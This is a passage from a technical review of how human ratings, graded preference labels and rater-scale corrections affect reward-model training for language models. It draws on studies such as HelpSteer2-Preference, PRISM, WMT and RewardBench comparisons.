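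For reward models, these results suggest that average ratings usually identify the better of two clearly different groups of responses, but are much less reliable for measuring how much better it is. However, the results come from people rating their own lives on an 11-point scale. People rating AI responses may use the steps differently, especially if written guidelines define each one.

### Calibration questions

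A researcher can measure how people use a scale by asking everyone to rate the same things. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, gave 18 such calibration questions to 3,358 workers on Mechanical Turk. Nine were visual, such as how dark a circle is or how curvy a line is. The other nine were vignettes, short descriptions of a situation that people rate as if they were in it. The workers answered every question on a slider from 0 to 100.

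When Benjamin and colleagues plotted one group's average answers against another's, the points lay close to a straight line. The same was true of individuals who answered a survey with many more questions. This is good evidence for linear corrections, which Wang and Shah had criticised as too simple for how people really distort their ratings. But Benjamin and colleagues point out that it shows only that people's scales are linear relative to one another, so the scales could still all be curved in the same way.

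People's scales differed a lot in both offset and slope. The offsets had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, somewhat less than the 11 points Raj estimated on PRISM. For 95% of people, the slopes were between 0.4 and 1.6 times the average. At those extremes, the same improvement adds 4 points to one person's rating and 16 to another's. Age, income, education and other characteristics explained only 7% of the variation in offsets and 14% of the variation in slopes, so developers could not correct well for these differences using demographics alone.

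Eighteen questions were too few to measure one person accurately. The typical error was 4.1 points for an offset and 0.27 for a slope. Benjamin and colleagues therefore advise against correcting individual answers, mainly because dividing by a slope near zero gives absurd results. They correct averages and other group statistics instead.

Shrinkage can also address this problem, because it moves extreme slopes towards the average before anyone divides by them. The formula for $w$ in the section on shrinkage would keep about 79% of a person's measured difference from the average offset and a little over half of their difference from the average slope. Eighteen shared items per rater would therefore be enough for a useful partial correction if the raters of AI responses vary as much as these workers did.

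The items would need to resemble the responses that developers want to correct. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in how people use scales is common to all kinds of question, and the rest is specific to the question's subject. People's average answers about their own wellbeing had a correlation of only 0.12 with their average answers to the visual questions, and 0.39 with their average answers to the vignettes.

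The higher figure may be misleading because, as the economist Angus Deaton objected, a vignette leaves out most of a situation, and people may fill in the rest from their own lives. If they do, two people rate different situations, and a happy person's higher rating looks like leniency. AI responses suit this method better because raters see the whole text. Raters can still differ in what they know, though. An expert may rate an answer low for a subtle error that others miss, and a calibration set would wrongly record the expert as strict.

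### Standardised scores in translation evaluation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have years of experience with correcting raters. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks competing systems, and since 2016 it has used people's scores from 0 to 100. Its organisers convert each score $x$ into a standardised score,

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rater's scores, or of the scores in one batch of 100 to 200 sentences. This corrects offset and slope fully, without shrinkage.

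At WMT in 2022, several people scored the same set of translations. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) found that they used the 0–100 range in very different ways.

But standardising assumes that every rater receives equally good and equally varied translations. Suppose one accurate rater scores two translations 80 and 90, and another accurate rater scores two worse ones 40 and 50. Standardising turns both pairs of scores into −1 and 1, so the translation that scored 50 now ranks above the one that scored 80.

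WMT's history shows how easily this assumption can fail. In 2018, a standard batch contained an equal share of translations from every system. In 2019, the organisers began showing people whole documents and filled the batches at random, without trying to include every system, so a batch could contain mostly good or mostly bad translations. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, warned that such changes had moved the protocol away from its original statistical assumptions and put the rankings in doubt.

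Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested standardising more directly. Thirteen professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, and a formula turned the errors into scores. Each translation had three raters. Riley and colleagues then simulated smaller studies by randomly sampling these ratings, and checked how often a repeated study confirmed all the significant differences between systems found in the first.

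They only weakly recommend standardising scores, because it helped most in studies that were badly designed in other ways. They strongly recommend having one rater score every system's translation of the same document, so that a strict rater lowers all the systems' scores together.

With a fixed budget, Riley and colleagues also prefer rating many translations once to rating half as many twice. That is sensible for ranking systems, but it leaves no shared items for estimating raters' scales. Developers who want magnitudes comparable across prompts would have to spend part of their budget on having several raters rate the same items.

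A shared calibration set is one way to provide it. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022), evaluators of different languages all scored a common set with agreed scores. If evaluators scored the set too high, the researchers lowered those evaluators' other scores by the same amount. A second version also used scores for human translations as a fixed point, so the researchers could correct both slope and offset. But a straight line always fits two points exactly, so this method can't reveal a curved scale.

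### Whether a rater's scale lasts

Benjamin and colleagues asked some people calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later. Nearly 90% of the variation in slopes persisted, but only about half of the variation in offsets did. The stability of slopes is encouraging for comparing improvements across prompts, which depends on them. The results are less encouraging for Raj's method, which gained mostly from correcting offsets, although his corrections still worked on the last fifth of PRISM's ratings.

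Drift is also a reason to shrink estimates of raters' offsets further. If half the variation in offsets persists after seven weeks and the rest is unrelated to its earlier value, the best estimate of a rater's offset at that point is half the original offset, even if the original was measured perfectly.

Researchers who study exam marking usually describe strictness with a many-facet Rasch model, which treats a score as a series of steps that a piece of work may or may not pass. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to ratings of summaries by people and by language models. The chance that rater $j$ gives summary $i$ a score of $c+1$ instead of $c$ satisfies

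$$\log\frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)}=\theta_i-\rho_j-\delta_d-\tau_c,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the summary's quality, $\rho_j$ the rater's severity, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of scoring well on attribute $d$, and $\tau_c$ the difficulty of the step. If the right-hand side is 1 for a step from 3 to 4, the rater is 2.7 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. For a rater whose severity is 1 higher, the two scores are equally likely.

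This model suits five-point ratings better than a straight line because its steps can be unequal. That might help with the short scales on which Raj's method may struggle. But all raters share the same steps, each rater has an offset but no slope, and severity stays constant. A rater who becomes stricter halfway through gets one average severity, which is wrong for both halves. Language models used as raters need a rater term too. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech and found that the language models differed from human raters in severity and in how they used the scale.

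A person's use of a scale can also shift within minutes. Knowles and Lo looked at sentences that the same person had scored twice, once in the original document and once after reading deliberately damaged translations of other sentences. Scores given after the damaged translations tended to be slightly lower. If the same is true of AI responses, a rating depends a little on what the rater read just before.

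### Rating the same thing twice

Individual ratings may be unstable even if a scale is stable on average. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people in PRISM and PluriHarms who had rated nearly the same thing more than once.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM that the same person had rated. The two ratings differed by 15 points or more in 136 of them, or 20%. In 44 of the 136, the prompt and response were exactly the same. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These cases were selected for their large differences, so they do not show how often people give identical text very different ratings.

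PluriHarms gives a better idea of the rate. Its 100 raters scored three pairs of prompts, each pair being one request worded two ways.

| Difference between the two ratings | Share of 281 cases |
|---|---|
| 15 points or less | 70.8% |
| 16 to 30 points | 12.5% |
| More than 30 points | 16.7% |

Large differences are more common than normally distributed errors would produce. If the errors followed a normal distribution and 29% of the differences were above 15 points, only about 3.5% would be above 30. The actual share is nearly five times as high. Either people are usually consistent but occasionally give a completely different answer, or some raters are much less consistent than others.

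James and Stein's theorem assumes a normal distribution, and a few extreme ratings can badly distort a line fitted by least squares. Developers might do better with methods that limit the influence of such ratings. Wang and Shah's guarantee is safer in this respect because it does not require normally distributed errors.

Less consistent raters were also more lenient. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale itself may explain some of the relationship between inconsistency and leniency, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a bias as well as noise, but leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce better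 reward models.

Consistent ratings don't necessarily measure the right thing, either. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who differ on whether "helpful" means informative, emotionally supportive or practical. Each could give the same response the same rating every time, and a correction for slope and offset would still combine three different qualities into one.

### Whether ratings and comparisons agree

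Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons often disagree, but most of the disagreements involve ties, so they may not rule out the consistency that Wang and Shah's theorem requires. The table below breaks down the results for people and for the language model GPT-3.5.

| Result | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
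| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in the comparison only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Among pairs where people's ratings and comparisons both had a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time. These disagreements are the main problem for the theorem.

However, Bansal and colleagues had 13 people rate responses and another 13 compare them, so this figure includes ordinary disagreement between people, which may explain most of it. If a tie on one side counts as half an agreement, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time, while different people's comparisons agreed with each other 62.7% of the time. But the table combines three people's answers for each task, which should remove some noise and raise agreement, so part of the disagreement may still come from the difference between the tasks.

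Two other results suggest the same. GPT-3.5 did both tasks, and in 38% of the pairs where neither task produced a tie, it rated one response higher but chose the other. This tests a single rater, although the rater is an old language model and not a person. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of two responses shown together. These ranked the responses differently from ratings given separately on 58% of pairs, including ties. Seeing an alternative may therefore be what changes the judgement, whether the rater then picks a winner or gives two numbers.

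The theorem's guarantee still holds if the disagreements are random mistakes. But some of Bansal and colleagues' examples suggest that people weigh accuracy more heavily when they compare responses than when they rate them. If so, ratings and comparisons measure different qualities. Scores would then help recover the order that people's ratings imply, which may not be the order that a reward model trained on comparisons is meant to learn.

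HelpSteer2's data are more reassuring, since differences between its ratings closely tracked the strength of people's preferences. But its raters scored both responses to a prompt one after the other, so they always had an alternative in mind. The theorem is most useful when each person sees only one response, but that is also when ratings are least certain to track the strength of preferences.

### The strongest and weakest assumptions

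The best-supported assumption is that different raters' scales are approximately linear functions of one another. The direct evidence comes from thousands of people, though mostly from questions about circles, lines and imagined situations. This assumption justifies converting different raters' scores to a common scale, but the gaps between scores on that scale could still be wrong if the raters' scales are all curved in the same way.

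The weakest assumption is that a person's separate ratings follow the same order as their comparisons. Wang and Shah's theorem, which was meant to assume as little as possible about raters, depends on it, while the linear corrections they criticised have stronger evidence behind them. A better test would have the same people rate and compare the same AI responses, and do each task twice. If their ratings disagreed with their comparisons no more often than the two rounds of each task disagreed with each other, noise would be enough to explain the disagreement.

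## Whether reward models trained on ratings do better

If ratings hold information about magnitude that comparisons lack, training on ratings might produce better reward models. A fair test needs people to both rate and compare the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected such data for HelpSteer2-Preference.

### The same responses, rated and compared

After rating the two responses to a prompt for HelpSteer2, each rater picked the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. Wang and colleagues recorded this preference as a number from −3 to 3. Raters could reject both responses as invalid but could not call a tie.

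Under the written guidelines, "slightly better" meant a difference in clarity, formatting or taste between equally correct responses, and "much better" meant a serious difference, such as one between a correct answer and an incorrect one. Unlike choice frequencies, these labels describe how much a difference matters, so they could in principle keep a typo from outweighing a dangerous dose of a medicine.

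Three to five people judged most pairs. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three labels closest to one another and rounded their average. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three labels were still more than two points apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 of about 10,700 pairs. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88.

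This kind of cleaning can remove the cases where magnitude matters most. Suppose three people compare the safe and the dangerous medical answers. One notices the dose and gives the safe answer a 3, while the others miss it and give a 1 and a −1. The labels are four points apart, so the pair is dropped from the dataset. Correcting for each rater would instead mean using that person's other labels to estimate whether the 3 was careless, exaggerated or well founded.

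Ratings captured large differences well. In 93.4% of pairs with a strong preference, the helpfulness ratings differed by 3 or 4 points. This is consistent with the overall correlation of 0.90 mentioned earlier. The ratings mainly missed small differences, such as those in the 45.5% of equally rated pairs where raters still had a consistent preference.

### Scores on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench. This benchmark has 2,985 tasks, each with a better and a worse response, and its overall score is the average pair accuracy across four categories.

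| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin for strength | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, after extrapolation | 94.1 |

Regression on ratings beat plain Bradley-Terry by 1.5 points, but most of that lead disappeared once the Bradley-Terry loss accounted for how strongly raters preferred one response to the other. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in it.

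These differences are small for a benchmark of this size. If every task counted equally, each score would have a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues also tried three learning rates for each method, tested up to four saved versions of the model at each rate on RewardBench, and reported the best score. The extrapolation step moves the model's weights further in the direction the second stage of training moved them. They tried 29 settings for how far to move the weights, again on RewardBench, so the last 0.4 points are weak evidence of a better model.

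A further experiment helps explain the combined model's lead. Wang and colleagues replaced the real comparisons in the second stage with comparisons derived from the helpfulness ratings. The model then scored 92.9, no better than the 93.0 from regression alone, whereas real comparisons raised the score to 93.7. Real comparisons therefore seem to add information that separate ratings lack, probably about small differences between equally rated responses. Reversing the order of the two stages gave a score of only 92.2.

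Accounting for preference strength made almost no difference when Wang and colleagues trained language models directly on the comparisons with DPO. On Arena-Hard, the plain, margin and weighted versions won 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% of the time, all slightly below the starting model's 55.7%. Reinforcement learning with the best reward model reached 58.6% with one algorithm and 85.0% with another, so the choice of algorithm mattered far more than how strength was handled.

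All these scores date from October 2024, when 94.1 was the highest of more than 140 on the RewardBench leaderboard.

### Forty smaller models

A much larger experiment on the same data gave a very different result. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models from each of 40 language models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, one with regression on HelpSteer2's ratings and one with plain Bradley-Terry on its comparisons. The regression models averaged 75.6 on RewardBench, and the Bradley-Terry models averaged 62.6. Regression scored higher with 37 of the 40 language models.

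Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows as language models get stronger, which would explain why the two methods were nearly equal at 70 billion parameters. Their scores don't support this. The average gap was 5 points for the 12 models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and over 16 points for the 28 larger ones. It was widest, at 28 points, for the largest model.

The training set-up is a likelier explanation. Ahrabian and colleagues trained for one pass over the comparisons and two over the ratings. There were also fewer comparisons, because cleaning had removed a third of the pairs. With 64 examples per update, the Bradley-Terry models received only about 106 updates and the regression models more than 600. Many of the Bradley-Terry models scored below 60, where guessing would score 50, so they may have been undertrained. More passes would not easily fix this, because Wang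 and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models overfitted after one pass, and Ahrabian and colleagues also saw more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry training.

Other results on the same comparisons support this explanation. With Llama-3.1-8B, plain Bradley-Terry scored 68.7 in the study of 40 models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* trained a model of the same family and size on HelpSteer2's comparisons for eight passes, and it scored 80.2 with a margin and 75.7 with a weight. The comparisons evidently hold more information than the model that scored 68.7 learned from them.

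The regression model also used comparison data. To combine its five predicted attributes into one reward, Ahrabian and colleagues searched for the weights that best predicted people's choices in a held-out part of HelpSteer2-Preference. Their results are good evidence that regression is easier to train on a small dataset, but they provide little evidence about whether ratings contain magnitudes that comparisons lack.

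### Four ways to use the strength of a preference

A graded comparison lies between a plain comparison and a rating, and researchers have built it into the loss in several ways. Write $d=r_w-r_l$ for the reward gap between the preferred response and the other one, and $m$ for the strength, from 1 for slightly better to 3 for much better. Developers at Meta put the strength inside the Bradley-Terry loss as a margin when they trained Llama 2, and Wang and colleagues put it outside as a weight:

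$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(d-m),\qquad L_{\text{weight}}=-m\log\sigma(d).$$

With the margin, a stronger preference needs a larger reward gap to reach the same loss. If raters called a response much better and the model scores it 1 higher than the other, the loss is 2.13, the same as if they called it slightly better and the model scored it 1 lower. Wang and colleagues think such high losses on correct predictions can push the model away from those predictions. The weight instead makes a strong preference count three times as much as a slight one, without specifying how large the gap should be. It may help mainly because raters seldom make mistakes about strong preferences, so better scores with a weight could come from more accurate information about which response is better.

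Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn each label into a probability $p$ and use

$$L_{\text{soft}}=-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d).$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(d)=p$. If "slightly better" means 75%, training moves the gap toward 1.1, and a larger gap would increase the loss.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* uses ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories. It learns thresholds $\zeta_1<\zeta_2<\zeta_3$ that divide the possible reward gaps into bands, and the chance that a rater gives strength $k$ is

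$$P(k)=\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-d)-\sigma(\zeta_k-d),$$

with $\zeta_4$ set to infinity. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the label that the rater gave. Developers don't have to decide in advance how much further apart "much better" is than "slightly better", because the data determine the thresholds.

These losses treat magnitude very differently, as the earlier example shows. In the first pair, 99 of 100 raters find the response without a typo slightly better. In the second, 20 raters notice a dangerous dose and find the safe response much better. The other 80 miss it and split evenly, half slightly preferring each response. The table gives the reward gaps that minimise each loss. These are new calculations that set "slightly better" and "much better" to 75% and 95% for soft labels, and use thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 for ordinal regression.

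| Loss | Gap for the typo | Gap for the dose | Typo's weight relative to the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 4.60 | 0.41 | 11.3 |
| Margin | 5.59 | 1.15 | 4.9 |
| Weight | 4.60 | 0.92 | 5.0 |
| Soft labels | 1.07 | 0.36 | 2.9 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.49 | 0.47 | 1.1 |

Ordinal regression does best because, when nearly all raters call a response slightly better, it places the gap inside the "slightly better" band, however many people agree. But it still treats the typo as about as serious as the dose, because the few raters who notice the danger have only three levels for saying how bad it is. With payments, the dose counted about a hundred times as much as the typo.

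Soft labels would lose their advantage if developers gave raters the instructions Liu and colleagues propose, which define "slightly better" as a response that 75% of the population would prefer. Nearly everyone prefers the version without the typo, so raters following these instructions should give it the strongest label. The label would then forecast how often people choose a response, which doesn't measure how much better they think it is.

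### What graded labels gained

In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, reward models trained with margins did no better than plain Bradley-Terry models, while those trained with weights scored 1.2 points higher. Liu and colleagues found larger gains from soft labels when they tested small language models on RewardBench.

| Labels used in training | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
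|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels, including a tie | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Most of the improvement came from adding a tie option, and finer levels added at most a point. However, Liu and colleagues generated the labels from an existing reward model, not from people, and did so in a way that made the average label always equal the true probability. Real raters who overuse "much better" would break that condition, and the experiment included no lenient or strict raters.

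*Beyond Binary Preferences* trained reward models from three language models on people's labels from HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. The table shows averages over the six combinations of language model and dataset. RM-Bench is a newer benchmark that tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and avoid favoring responses for their attractive style.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
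|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Weight | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Ordinal regression | 78.5 | 63.8 |

Ordinal regression led on average, but on RewardBench it beat the best of the other three losses in only three of the six combinations. Its lead also depended on making the thresholds symmetric, so that "response 1 is much better" mirrors "response 2 is much better". Without that restriction, its RewardBench average fell to 75.1. The tables don't include a plain Bradley-Terry model, so they compare ways of using preference strength but don't show how much using it helps.

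Gains like these may not come from the information in the strengths. When Kaufmann and colleagues trained their ranking method on randomly assigned strengths, it still predicted held-out choices in MultiPref better than their main Bradley-Terry model. The ranking loss seems to prevent overfitting even when the strengths are meaningless. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, only informative strengths helped.

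### What pair accuracy cannot detect

These benchmarks use pair accuracy, so a reward model could learn much better magnitudes from ratings without scoring any higher on RewardBench. It could also gain several points while its magnitudes stayed wrong.

One experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences* shows how little such a benchmark depends on magnitude. The researchers shifted strength labels by one level. Even when they shifted every label, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for the original labels. They attribute this to the learned thresholds, which can absorb a consistent shift, but a test that hardly responds to strength would also be expected to give this result.

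They tested preference strength more directly by predicting the labels of 448 held-out pairs on the seven-point scale from −3 to 3. Ordinal regression predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. For the other losses, the researchers fitted thresholds after training, and the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. Always answering "equal" would do better than that, at about 22% and 55%, going by the distribution of labels in HelpSteer2-Preference. Ordinal regression clearly beats this baseline, so reward models can learn some magnitude from graded labels. However, those labels still contain any nonlinearity that the raters' scales share.

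The researchers also report that ordinal regression reduces the severity of errors by 87%, but this is harder to interpret because rewards from different losses have different units. When plain Bradley-Terry ranked a pair wrongly, it put the wrong response ahead by 3.83 on average, compared with 0.50 for ordinal regression. However, the ordinal method penalises large thresholds, which keeps its rewards small. A fair comparison would divide each error by the same model's typical reward gap.

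Kaufmann and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing a different measure, the correlation over pairs of responses between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps in quality. For responses of quality 2, 4 and 8, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 put every pair in the right order but have a correlation of 0.87, while rewards of −2, −4 and −8 put every pair in the wrong order and have a correlation of 1. The measure can therefore complement pair accuracy but not replace it. It also requires the true qualities, so the researchers could calculate it only in simulations. In these, using response times as a sign of how strong a preference was improved both the gaps and the order, and their method needed 61 to 83% as much data as Bradley-Terry to match it.

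Reward gaps also affect how fast a language model learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with perfect pair accuracy can make training arbitrarily slow. For example, rewards of 1.000, 1.001 and 1.002 can rank three responses correctly but barely favour the best one. A less accurate reward model with wider gaps can produce a better language model in the same training time.

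Researchers disagree about how well benchmark scores predict the result of training. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a negative correlation in its experiments, where accuracy on the prompts used for training was a better predictor. Those experiments measured improvement with another reward model, so they don't show what people would prefer. Still, they make a lead of one or two benchmark points a weak reason to choose ratings over comparisons. Raj tested trained language models, as did Whitfill and Slocum, but neither experiment tested ordinary ratings against comparisons of the same responses.

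### Rewards for different prompts

Ratings were expected to help most with comparing responses to different prompts. *Poolwise* (2026) measures how much of the variation in scores is between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. The share is 2% for people's helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, but 57% for the rewards from Wang and colleagues' released reward model. That model was first trained by regression on ratings, but its last stage used the Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't fix a zero point for each prompt. Its rewards went as low as −33.5, although the ratings it first learned from ran from 0 to 4. If rejection sampling pooled responses to many prompts and selected among them using these rewards, the selection would therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the response.

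The ratings may not be comparable across prompts either. Hard prompts should produce two poor responses more often than easy prompts do, so the ratings of the two responses should be positively correlated. In HelpSteer2, however, the correlation between the two helpfulness ratings was −0.08. Raters saw both responses and may have scored each against the other. If so, a 4 partly means "better than the other response", and a model trained by regression on these ratings would learn little about which prompts had good answers.

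### What developers collect now

Developers have kept asking raters how strongly they prefer a response, though they haven't always used the answers. According to Liu and colleagues, the Llama 3 team asked raters for four levels of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the rest. Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses the weighted Bradley-Terry loss for its conventional reward models. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses margins, by default 1, 2, 3 and so on, which assumes that the steps between levels are equal.

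Nvidia's more recent pipelines train on ratings and comparisons together. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, a language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. The model gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6 for which response is better and by how much. In training, it is rewarded for matching the recorded values of all three scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same approach and compares every pair of responses to a prompt. Because the model always sees two responses together, its helpfulness scores may have the same weakness as HelpSteer2's ratings.

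None of the reward models in this section used shrinkage or any other correction for individual raters. Wang and colleagues averaged similar labels and dropped unusual ones, which reduces noise but not any leniency that a pair's raters share. There was room for improvement, since *Poolwise* puts the reliability of a single rater's score in HelpSteer2, checked against the other raters, at 0.62 for helpfulness and only 0.26 for coherence. A correction could reduce any disagreement that may come from differences in how people use the scale, but not any that comes from random error. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so outside researchers cannot separate the two or retrain these models on corrected ratings.
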